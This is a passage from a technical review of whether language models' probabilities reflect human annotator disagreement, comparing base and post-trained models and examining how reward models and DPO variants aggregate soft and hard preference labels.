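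A model can be well calibrated without its uncertainty matching disagreement among annotators, because calibration is an average over questions. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 pairs, it is equally well calibrated whether 60% of people prefer A on every pair or everyone prefers A on 60 pairs and B on the other 40.

A single probability can also mix uncertainty about annotators' preferences with disagreement among them. A model might assign equal probability to everyone preferring A and to only 20% of people preferring it. Its best forecast that the next annotator will prefer A is then 0.6, even though it assigns zero probability to the true share being 60%.

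### Two measures of agreement with annotators

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, assess models with two measures. Let p be the share of annotators who give an item a certain label, and q the model's estimate of that share. The variance of the annotators' labels is p(1 − p), which is largest when they split evenly and zero when they all agree. The measures are:

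variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) across items

distributional distance = average of |p − q| across items.

A high variance correlation means that the model is least certain about the items that divide people most. A low distance means that its estimates are close to the actual shares. Either measure can look good while the other looks bad, as these cases from Ni and colleagues show:

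| Annotators' shares | Model's estimates | Annotators' variances | Model's variances | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.09 and 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.22 | 0.07 |

In the top row, 20% of annotators choose A, but the model predicts 80%. The variances are equal, but the model predicts the wrong majority. In the middle row, the model correctly identifies the more divisive item but greatly understates the disagreement on both. In the bottom row, its estimates are close, but it rates the less divisive item as more divisive.

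Both measures depend only on the share of annotators who chose each label. They can therefore reveal an uninformed model, but they give the same score whether annotators disagree with each other or are each torn between labels.

### Results by type of model and method

Ni and colleagues tested post-trained models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. They tested no base models. Some of the models were assistants trained on human preferences, and these answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The others were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller reasoning models from the same series, whose training rewards correct answers to checkable problems. The models had to recognise hate speech, recognise three kinds of emotion in Reddit comments, and predict which chatbot answers annotators in HelpSteer2 found more helpful.

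The researchers got each model's estimate either by asking it for the percentage of annotators who would choose a label or by asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the replies. Stated percentages had the better variance correlation in 95% of 120 comparisons and the smaller distance in 92.5%, while counting replies usually predicted the majority label better. But counting was at a disadvantage in measuring disagreement because the prompt asked only for the most likely label. If 60% of people choose A, a model that predicts this split perfectly should name A all ten times, which gives an estimate of 100%.

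The table shows average results for stated percentages on two of the tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt. ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on thousands of annotators' labels, provides a comparison. "Contested items" are those on which at least two annotators, making up at least a third of the total, disagreed with the majority.

| Model | Helpfulness: variance correlation | Helpfulness: distance on contested items | Hate speech: variance correlation | Hate speech: distance on contested items |
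|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, direct answer | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Assistant, step-by-step reasoning | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning model | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| ModernBERT | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The models were much worse at predicting which items annotators would disagree about when the task was judging helpfulness rather than hate speech, although judging helpfulness is closer to AI feedback. ModernBERT's helpfulness results show why both measures are necessary. Its predictions came within 9 percentage points of the annotators' shares on contested pairs, but its variance correlation was zero. A model that predicted a fairly even split for every pair would produce the same pattern.

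Always answering 50% would give a distance of at most 0.17 on contested items, because the majority never exceeds two thirds. The assistants and reasoning models averaged above 0.17 on all five tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models weren't told that the items were contested, but it does show that they often predicted broad agreement where people were split.

Step-by-step reasoning usually improved the assistants' estimates. But the reasoning models beat the assistants in only 18% of comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the related assistant DeepSeek-V3 gave different estimates. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them identically, while DeepSeek-V3's reasoning covered how people's backgrounds might differ. Training on problems with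 one correct answer may encourage this focus on the guidelines.

Larger models were generally better, but size helped more with predicting the majority label than with predicting disagreement. Adding five worked examples to the prompt helped with hate speech but made the helpfulness estimates worse in every comparison of distance.

These experiments didn't use the token probabilities from which researchers usually compute a preference probability, but an older study did. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) estimated models' distributions over sentence-inference labels from log-probabilities and from repeated samples. Both methods failed to capture human disagreement, and did worst on the items that divided people most. Ni and colleagues object that the study's prompts never asked the models to consider disagreement. The objection matters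 less for AI feedback, because its prompts normally don't ask for that either.

### Emotion labels and a test of base models

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) tested base models against individual annotators' labels. The annotators marked the emotions in some Reddit comments and the moral concerns in others, and could give one comment several labels. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.

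The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. The chat version generally predicted the labels more accurately, but when the researchers read the labels' probabilities directly, the base version had the better negative log-likelihood, a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. They also showed each version two labels at a time, asked which fitted better, and combined the results with the Bradley–Terry formula. This method resembles the way researchers ask for a preference between two answers. The base and chat versions scored about the same with it.

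The base model's advantage may therefore reflect its lower confidence more than any information it has about who disagrees. Ma and colleagues warn that giving every label the same low probability can also produce a good score, since most labels don't apply to most comments. The tests used 200 comments from each dataset, averaging between three and four annotators per comment. In further tests with Llama 3, larger and post-trained models put more of their probability on a single label. On a set of tweets, the smallest base model most often gave its top emotion a probability of around 40%, while the largest post-trained models often gave theirs close to 100%.

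Inoshita and colleagues ran a larger experiment on emotions, but only with post-trained models. They took 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five annotators, and had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B label every comment 40 times. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of human and model labels, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

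The four models' average divergences were between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for RoBERTa, a much smaller model that other developers had trained on the same dataset. The models' uncertainty was also only weakly correlated with the annotators', at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

Disagreement between annotators can't explain most of this gap. On comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion, the four models' divergences were still 0.31 to 0.56, while RoBERTa's was 0.10. In these cases the models missed something that was clear to the annotators, which fits the description of an uninformed model. They did well on emotions that people express with obvious words, such as gratitude, and badly on approval and realisation, which readers often have to infer from context.

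Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model's soft labels closer to the annotators', but this may be due more to added variety than to better identification of divisive comments. For GPT-5.4-mini, the divergence from the annotators' labels fell from 0.575 to 0.554, but the correlation between its uncertainty and theirs also fell slightly, from 0.216 to 0.209.

### Disagreement over the same texts

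Several models together may reveal more about human disagreement than one model's probability does. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. They labelled 100 texts from each study themselves and gave the same instructions to 13 models, none of which they list as a base model.

The models disagreed with one another more on texts that also divided the three researchers. The study measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that gave a text a certain label. This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 where they weren't. The averages were similar in the other seven, at 0.085 and 0.239.

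Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared disagreement to ambiguous texts and instructions. To test this, they rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the researchers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the newer models also agreed more with the researchers, though two of the smaller ones agreed less. Since clearer rules had this effect, people could not have been divided mainly by values that the rules left open.

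However, the three researchers were all doctoral students at one university, so their values and experience may have differed less than those of annotators in general. The study also measured disagreement across 13 models, whereas an AI feedback label usually comes from one. If several models share a misconception, they can agree on a text that people disagree about.

Evidence on single models is mixed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models questions about court opinions with an option for "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. But in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, GPT-4o-mini, a post-trained model, had an average confidence of 0.96 on comments that people often labelled differently. The option to express doubt may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o switched to a neutral option when offered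 one in the study by Khan and colleagues. Neither result is evidence about base models' token probabilities.

### What the probabilities are worth in regression

A probability can be informative even when it doesn't equal the share of people who would choose a label. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested this with regression, which social scientists use to estimate, for example, how much more opinion appears in partisan news than in centrist news. They prompted GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for every category a text might belong to, then compared regressions that used these probabilities with regressions that used only each model's top category. All three models were post-trained, and the probabilities came from their written replies, not from their token probabilities.

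On 3,575 news sentences, each with five human labels, the models' stated probabilities were closer to the annotators' split than the top category alone. That is unsurprising, because a single label can never match a split vote. Among sentences a model labelled factual, a higher stated probability generally went with more human votes for "factual", which is better evidence that the probabilities contained information. The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled a mixture of the two.

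When the researchers used the models' output in place of human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate regression results than hard labels in only five of nine comparisons. They did better in all nine once the researchers corrected the output with a small random sample of human labels. In the simpler of two corrections, the value for each text is

corrected value = g + (S / π) × (Y − g),

where g is the model's probability for a category, Y is 1 if the human label is that category and 0 if not, π is the chance of sampling the text for human labelling, and S is 1 for sampled texts and 0 for the rest.

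Suppose g is 0.6, the human label would be 1, and the researcher samples one text in ten. If the text isn't in the sample, its value stays at 0.6. If it is, the value becomes 0.6 + 10 × 0.4, or 4.6. The average over all possible samples is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6, which is 1. The human labels therefore make the result right on average, however poor the model's probabilities are. Better probabilities mean smaller corrections and a less noisy result.

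With this correction, using the model's probabilities instead of hard labels reduced the error in the regression results by 3% to 21%. With a correction that also learned from the human labels how to adjust the model's output, the reduction was 0.6% to 4%. In both cases, the human labels determined what the regression was estimating, and the model's probabilities only made the estimate more precise. AI feedback that relies on a model's labels alone has no such correction, so an error in the model's estimate of what people prefer enters the training data.

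## Whether base models or post-trained models are closer to people

Two large comparisons from 2026 found that base models usually predict what people do in experiments better than post-trained models do. But people don't always do what they judge to be best. Someone may advise a friend to soak a wine stain overnight, then scrub the next one for two minutes and give up. One model could predict the advice and another the scrubbing, and each would be close to this person in a different way. Preference labels record which answer people judge to be better, so a base model that predicts behaviour well isn't necessarily a good substitute for annotators.

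### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the string is a real word and another if it isn't. A model reads the instructions, the items and the person's responses so far, and assigns a probability to the next response.

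Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. They scored each model by the negative log-likelihood of people's actual responses, which is like the loss in pretraining, so lower is better. They expressed the difference between base and post-trained models as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, post-trained models predicted people less well by 0.11 if they were trained to follow instructions, 0.14 if they were trained to reason, and 0.07 if they were trained to process images. The base model did better in almost every comparison.

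These effects are small, though their consistency across model families is more impressive. If both models' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the base model beat a random score from the post-trained model about 53% of the time.

One possible explanation is that post-trained models are too confident to capture the randomness in human behaviour. Suppose 60% of people press the left key and 40% press the right. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

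| Probability for the left key | Negative log-likelihood | People whose choice matches the model's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 1.23 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 40% |

Overconfidence alone raises the negative log-likelihood but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the model's most probable option stays the same. Binz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were also less accurate, so they must sometimes have given the highest probability to a different option from the one people chose.

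The gap for instruction-tuned models also widened across generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved. The gaps were largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. People make systematic errors when they reason, and training for correct answers gives a model little reward for predicting those errors.

Further training on human behaviour can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model trained on Psych-201's smaller predecessor, predicted responses in new tasks better than it did before that training, with an average d of 0.28. This agrees with the improvement Suh and colleagues achieved by training base models on opinion polls.

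Personal details about participants made almost no difference to prediction. Binz and colleagues placed a short interview before each transcript, giving facts such as the participant's age, gender, nationality and education. The effect ranged from a d of −0.02 to 0.02, and stayed minor even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The model may already have inferred most of the relevant information about age from the participant's earlier responses. Argyle and colleagues' success with backstories doesn't contradict this result, since they mainly predicted how groups voted. For AI feedback, the result suggests that giving a model a few facts about an annotator will do little to help it predict that person's labels.

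### Repeated games and single decisions

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games. In the bargaining game, players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller tries to talk a buyer into a purchase in each of 20 rounds. In the negotiation game, players negotiate the price of a single item. The study also used ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray, and the Battle of the Sexes, where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

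Each prompt contained the rules, the game so far and an unfinished line that called for a decision. Shapira and colleagues took the probabilities of words such as "accept" and "reject" and rescaled them in the same way as for a preference probability. They judged a model closer to people if its probabilities correlated more strongly with people's decisions. They then repeated the comparison with games that people played only once and with choices between two lotteries.

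| Decisions | Comparisons won by the base model | Comparisons won by the post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Ten-round classic games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models were closer to people in the repeated games, by 213 comparisons to 22, but post-trained models were closer in the one-shot games and lotteries. In the repeated bargaining games, post-trained models were also closer in the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models were closer from the second round onwards, by 82 to 4.

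The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Base models still won the repeated games by about five to one when both models received plain text, and also when both received the post-trained model's chat format. But the counts leave out about half of the possible comparisons, because Shapira and colleagues required both models to put at least 80% of their probability on the permitted decisions and at least one to predict people reasonably well. Qwen models supplied 97 of the remaining 235 comparisons, so the comparisons aren't fully independent. The models were also scored by correlation, which ignores constant errors. A model that overstated everyone's chance of accepting by 0.2 would score as well as one with the right probabilities, so a win doesn't show that a model correctly predicted what share of people would accept.

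### What people do and what they approve of

Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by distinguishing descriptive models, which predict what people do, from normative ones, which predict what people should do. Annotators reward answers that seem fair, cooperative and appropriate, so training on their labels shifts a model towards conduct that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation common in long games. The post-trained models did not do worse everywhere, as they should have if post-training had simply damaged their knowledge of people.

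The one-shot games provide some support. The researchers calculated each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The equilibrium correlated at 0.62 with what people chose, at 0.41 on average with the post-trained models' predictions and at 0.28 with the base models'. Post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium than base models were, and people were fairly close to it too in these games.

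But the player's record could also explain much of the reversal. From the second round onwards, the prompt shows what the person did earlier, and pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns in a document. A base model could predict that someone who has rejected three low offers will reject a fourth, whether or not people approve of rejecting them. Shapira and colleagues list the use of history among the possible causes and leave the question open. Psych-201's transcripts also contain each participant's earlier responses, so both studies found their large or consistent advantages for base models where the model could use a person's earlier behaviour.

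A prompt for AI feedback normally contains no such record. It has two answers and a request for a single verdict, so it is more like the opening round of a game, where post-trained models did better.

A model's answer can depend heavily on whether it is asked what people do or what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described 432 situations in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six post-trained models answered whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether they themselves would. On average, they said yes more than 90% of the time when asked whether reporting was right, but only about half the time when asked whether people would do it. Their own decisions followed their answers about what is right. For example, o3-mini judged that reporting a best friend's burglary was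 right, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty.

The study can't show which predictions were accurate, because its human check consisted of four annotators judging whether 80 of the cases should be reported. It also tested no base models. In an additional test of four post-trained OLMo models, one model's answer was yes in 84% of cases when asked what is right and 11% when asked what people do, while another's rates were 58% and 75%. The gap between the two rates therefore depends heavily on the model, and even its direction differs among post-trained models.

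Asking a model which of two answers is better resembles asking whether it is right to report a crime. Annotators are also asked which answer is better, so a post-trained model's tendency to favour what people endorse could be an advantage. But labelling is also behaviour, and someone who believes that accuracy matters most may still choose the longer answer after skimming both. Reproducing this habit helps a model predict the labels people actually give, though it leads to errors if the aim is to predict what they would endorse after checking the facts.

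The base models' advantage extends to judgments as well as actions. Psych-201 includes judgments about moral dilemmas, the grammaticality of sentences and the similarity of words, and Binz and colleagues found that base models had an advantage in every domain they examined. This is the best reason to think that some of the advantage might carry over to preference labels, though people don't compare two answers to a question in any of those tasks.

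### Near-unanimous models

Post-trained models are not always accurate about approval either. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible actions, and had ten people say which action was preferable. They collected 20 free-form replies to each request from each of 25 models and matched the replies to the two actions. In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait and check, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

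Even some frontier models favoured the less popular action in 15% to 20% of the scenarios where at least eight of the ten people agreed. Where people were split about evenly, a model's repeated replies agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Single replies from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time. If ten people each chose by tossing a coin, about 62% of them would choose the more common action on average, so chance can't explain the models' agreement.

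The researchers told the models to commit to one action, which may have hidden some uncertainty. They also tested the models' advice, not how the models label pairs of answers. Still, a developer who samples several verdicts from a post-trained judge could get the same label every time and mistake that for agreement among people.

Base models give more varied answers than post-trained models, but that variety doesn't necessarily reflect disagreement among people accurately. In an experiment described in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times each, and a program grouped answers with similar wording. The post-trained version's ten answers all fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base version. The base version's ten answers formed more than nine groups on average, but these questions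 have correct answers, so much of that variety probably came from differences in wording or from errors.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions directly with the distribution of people's answers. It combines 20 datasets, including OpinionQA, ChaosNLI and the DICES safety ratings. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than predicting an even split between the options. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed and lowered it on the most divisive ones. For a question with two options, post-training helped when more than roughly 76% of people chose the same answer and hurt when the split was closer.

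A base model with no information about a question could produce the same pattern, because an even split looks most accurate where people are divided, as in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' reanalysis of opinion polls. A post-trained model that confidently picks one side will do worse than an even split on divisive questions, but better on the others if it picks the right side. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 overall, barely better than an even split, and the best base model scored 15.9.

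Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training improved scores by 4.7 points overall. They estimate that the models' lower variety lowered scores by 1.7 points, while other effects, probably including better understanding of instructions, raised them by 6.5. They took base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but asked post-trained models to write percentages. When they used letter probabilities for post-trained models too, the scores fell sharply, often far below zero. Post-trained models can therefore have useful information about disagreement that doesn't appear in their token probabilities.

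Post-training can also change how often a model takes a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured political stances and found that the base version of Gemma-3-12B gave neutral answers 3.1% of the time and the post-trained version 22.1%. Llama and Qwen models changed in the same direction. A test that forces a choice between two answers would not show this change.

### What a direct test would need

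None of these studies tests base and post-trained models on many people's choices between the same two answers. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, come closer by using real judgments of writing. They had base and post-trained versions of two models rate texts on 24 criteria, then used the ratings to predict whether a conference accepted a paper, whether a US agency responded to a public comment, and whether readers upvoted a story. The score is the probability that these predictions rank a successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

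The post-trained version of Gemma-3-12B scored higher than the base version when rating papers (0.66 against 0.56), comments (0.65 against 0.60) and stories (0.64 against 0.56). But the base version did not reliably rate real texts above scrambled words in any of the three tasks. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the comparison can't separate knowledge of people's preferences from the ability to follow a rating instruction. Nik Khah and Bahreini's base judges did recognise scrambled stories when choosing between two texts, so paired comparisons might be a fairer test.

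A suitable test would use newly written answers, so that no model could have seen the labels in training. Dozens of people from a defined population would compare each pair of answers, and some would repeat the comparison later, to separate lasting disagreement from indecision. The annotators should not come only from the pool that labelled the model's post-training data, or the post-trained model might match their judgments better just by imitating that pool. They would say which answer is better and, separately, which one they would use, to test whether the difference between approval and behaviour matters for answers as it seems to in games.

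Both versions of each model would then judge the pairs in both orders, using several prompts, some written as documents in which people naturally give verdicts. The researchers would record token probabilities and stated percentages, and check that each judge could recognise a scrambled answer. They could score the predictions by the negative log-likelihood of individual labels, as Binz and colleagues did, and report divided pairs separately from pairs on which people agreed. Comparing each model with two simple baselines, an even split and a rule that always favours the longer answer, would show how much more the model had learned.

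The test would also need about 1,300 independent labels per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the 0.11 in Psych-201. Scoring both models on the same labels would reduce this number, but collecting many labels on each pair would increase it, because labels on the same pair are not independent.

Most of the evidence comes from open models well below the frontier, since companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. The most human-like model in Psych-201 was Qwen2.5-72B, a base model from an older generation, and newer Qwen generations have no base model of that size. Trends with model size also conflict among open models. Base models' advantage grew with size in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining games, whereas Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models were consistently ahead above 10 billion parameters. Frontier developers could run the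 test on their own base models, and Anthropic has already used the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a coin-flip experiment.

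## What happens when the judgment is used as training feedback

Suppose a base model passed that test perfectly, so that its preference probability always equalled the share of the target population who prefer answer A. An assistant trained on its labels might still not follow that population's preferences, because the developer also chooses which answers to compare, how to store the labels and how to train on them. Each of these choices can change which answer the training favours.

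### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

Training a reward model adjusts its scores until the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula fit the labels as well as possible. The loss for each pair is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, so it is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label. With only two answers, the reward model matches a label of 0.6 exactly by scoring the preferred answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the other.

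With three answers this is usually impossible, because the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the scores rank the answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all the rivals.

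At the best fit, changing any one score cannot lower the loss, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer, so answers with higher average actual win rates must have higher scores.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists the idealised conditions under which a reward model ranks answers by Borda count. The developer must know the true share of annotators who prefer one answer to the other in every pair, every answer must be free to take any score regardless of the others, and the best-fitting scores must be finite. Real reward models see few of the possible comparisons, and they compute every score with the same network, so changing one score changes others. As a result, a reward model can rank one answer below another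 even when every annotator prefers the first. The paper describes a proof of this for scores that are a weighted sum of an answer's features. Borda count therefore describes what reward models tend to do, but it may not hold in a particular case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. A base model's label also has hidden context, because it averages over possible authors and the reward model receives only the average. In Constitutional AI, the reward model's input also left out the principle the judge was given for each comparison.

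### One population, two winners

Suppose there are three answers to the wine stain question: the one-line tip (A), the page of instructions (B) and an essay on the chemistry of red wine (C). In a new population, 55% of people are in a hurry and rank them A, B, C. The other 45% want detail and rank them B, C, A. A judge that matches this population perfectly gives A a preference probability of 0.55 against each of B and C. It gives B a probability of 1 against C, because everyone prefers the instructions to the essay.

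| Answer | Win rates against its two rivals | Average with soft labels | Average with hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip (A) | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Instructions (B) | 0.45 and 1 | 0.725 | 0.5 |
| Essay (C) | 0.45 and 0 | 0.225 | 0 |

With soft labels, the instructions win because they are everyone's first or second choice. Hard labels round each 0.55 up to 1 and each 0.45 down to 0, so the tip wins, even though the judge, the people and the answers are the same.

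Fitting the soft labels gives the tip a score of 0, the instructions 0.53 and the essay −0.99. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 37% of people prefer the tip to the instructions, when 55% do. The labels were perfect, so the error comes from scoring all three answers on one scale.

The hard labels have no finite best fit, because widening the gaps between scores always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a small penalty on large scores fixes this and keeps the ranking by Borda count intact. Halpern and colleagues point out that applying Borda count to majority verdicts produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. They add that many prominent developers take a majority vote before fitting.

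A hard label has this effect only if it records the majority's choice. When a developer asks 100 people to compare the tip with the instructions and stores each reply as a separate label, about 55 labels favour the tip, and the reward model receives the same information as from one soft label. The same is true of a model judge if the developer samples its verdicts at a temperature of 1. If the developer always takes the more probable verdict, the 45% have no influence on that comparison, however many times the developer repeats it.

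Training on hard labels gives the tip to the 55% who want it most, while training on soft labels gives everyone at least their second choice. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones, but critics say it rewards blandness.

Neither kind of label records how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. If omitting it benefits 80% of users by 1 unit and harms the other 20% by 10 units (invented figures), users lose 1.2 units on average, but they still prefer the omission in 80% of comparisons.

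Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that two comparisons from each annotator can, under certain assumptions, reveal how preferences are distributed, while one comparison from each cannot. A base model that judges every pair in a separate prompt provides the equivalent of one comparison per author, so a developer who wanted to learn the distribution would have to collect several verdicts from the same simulated person.

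### Candidates and training methods

The result also depends on which answers are in the comparison. Without the essay, which nobody ranks first, the tip beats the instructions by 55% to 45%, even with soft labels. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the winner. If the candidates include nine slightly reworded versions of the tip, and people are evenly divided between any two of them, each version has an average win rate of 0.51 and the instructions fall to 0.505, so the tip wins again. Halpern and colleagues consider this a practical problem because language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

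Under Borda count, the 55% could also make their preferred answer win by lying. If they claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, the instructions' average would fall to 0.45, the essay's would rise to 0.50, and the tip would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. A base model mostly avoids this problem, since few of the people who wrote its training text were trying to influence a reward model.

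A different training method can reverse the result without any change to the soft labels. Nash learning from human feedback trains the model, without a reward model, to answer in the way that does as well as possible against any alternative in direct comparisons. The tip beats each rival by a majority, so the ideal solution is always to give the tip. If the majorities went in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the ideal solution would be to vary the answer.

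Reinforcement learning then exaggerates whatever ranking it receives. In the idealised case, the assistant's new probability for an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(k × score),

where k sets how far training may move the assistant. Suppose it starts out giving each of the three answers a third of the time. With the scores from soft labels and k = 1, it gives the instructions 55% of the time, the tip 33% and the essay 12%. With k = 5, it gives the instructions 93% of the time and the tip 7%, although the tip is most people's first choice. An assistant trained on an accurate record of disagreement therefore need not reproduce that disagreement in its answers.

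### Training on soft labels

Developers can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on the preference pairs. DPO uses the implicit reward that Razin and colleagues studied, so an answer's score is how much more probable it has become since training began. Standard DPO uses only which answer won each comparison, and it keeps widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

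*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways to use the proportions. Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains the assistant to match them, so with a label of 0.6 it widens the gap until the implied preference is 60% and then stops. The paper's own method, GDPO, uses the proportion to set how strongly the winner counts, and it can keep widening the gap past 60%. It multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the label, before computing the loss. A label of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 0.9, a label of 0.6 gives 0.2, and a label of 0.5 gives 0, so the assistant learns nothing from an even split.

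An instruction-tuned PaLM 2 model acted as the judge and supplied the soft labels. Its labels on ordinary preference datasets were mostly near-certain, so the researchers built new pairs on which it was less sure. They then trained a smaller PaLM 2 model with each method. The table shows how often the judge preferred the smaller model's answers to GPT-4's.

| Task | Before preference training | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
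|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning everyday activities | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Helpful dialogue | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 3.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |

GDPO did best on every task and beat cDPO by a wide margin on planning, where moderate labels were common. But cDPO was the best of the three at predicting the judge's labels for planning answers, including pairs from models it had not seen in training. Fitting preferences more accurately therefore did not lead to answers that were preferred more often. The paper attributes this to the assistants writing at a temperature of 0, since the most probable text under an accurately fitted distribution may not be the text people like best.

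The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so these win rates measure how well each method matched that judge's preferences, not whether people would agree. GDPO also doesn't protect minority preferences, because every label still marks one answer as the winner. In the stain example, if each answer could take any score, GDPO would rank the instructions first early in training, because everyone prefers them to the essay, but with enough training it would rank the tip above them.

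The case for fitting the proportions is stronger when the goal is to predict people. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either the full proportions of human labels or the majority label alone. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (ChaosNLI), rating politeness and recognising objects in ambiguous images. Compared with training on the majority label, training on the proportions reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' proportions by 32% on average. It raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and the annotators' also rose, from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI.

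These gains came from labels whose proportions were based on real people's votes, up to 100 per item. A model's soft label is less useful if its uncertainty doesn't match human disagreement. In Inoshita and colleagues' emotion experiment, the two were only weakly correlated, so an assistant trained to fit such labels would mostly learn the judge's own uncertainty.

### Three kinds of pluralism

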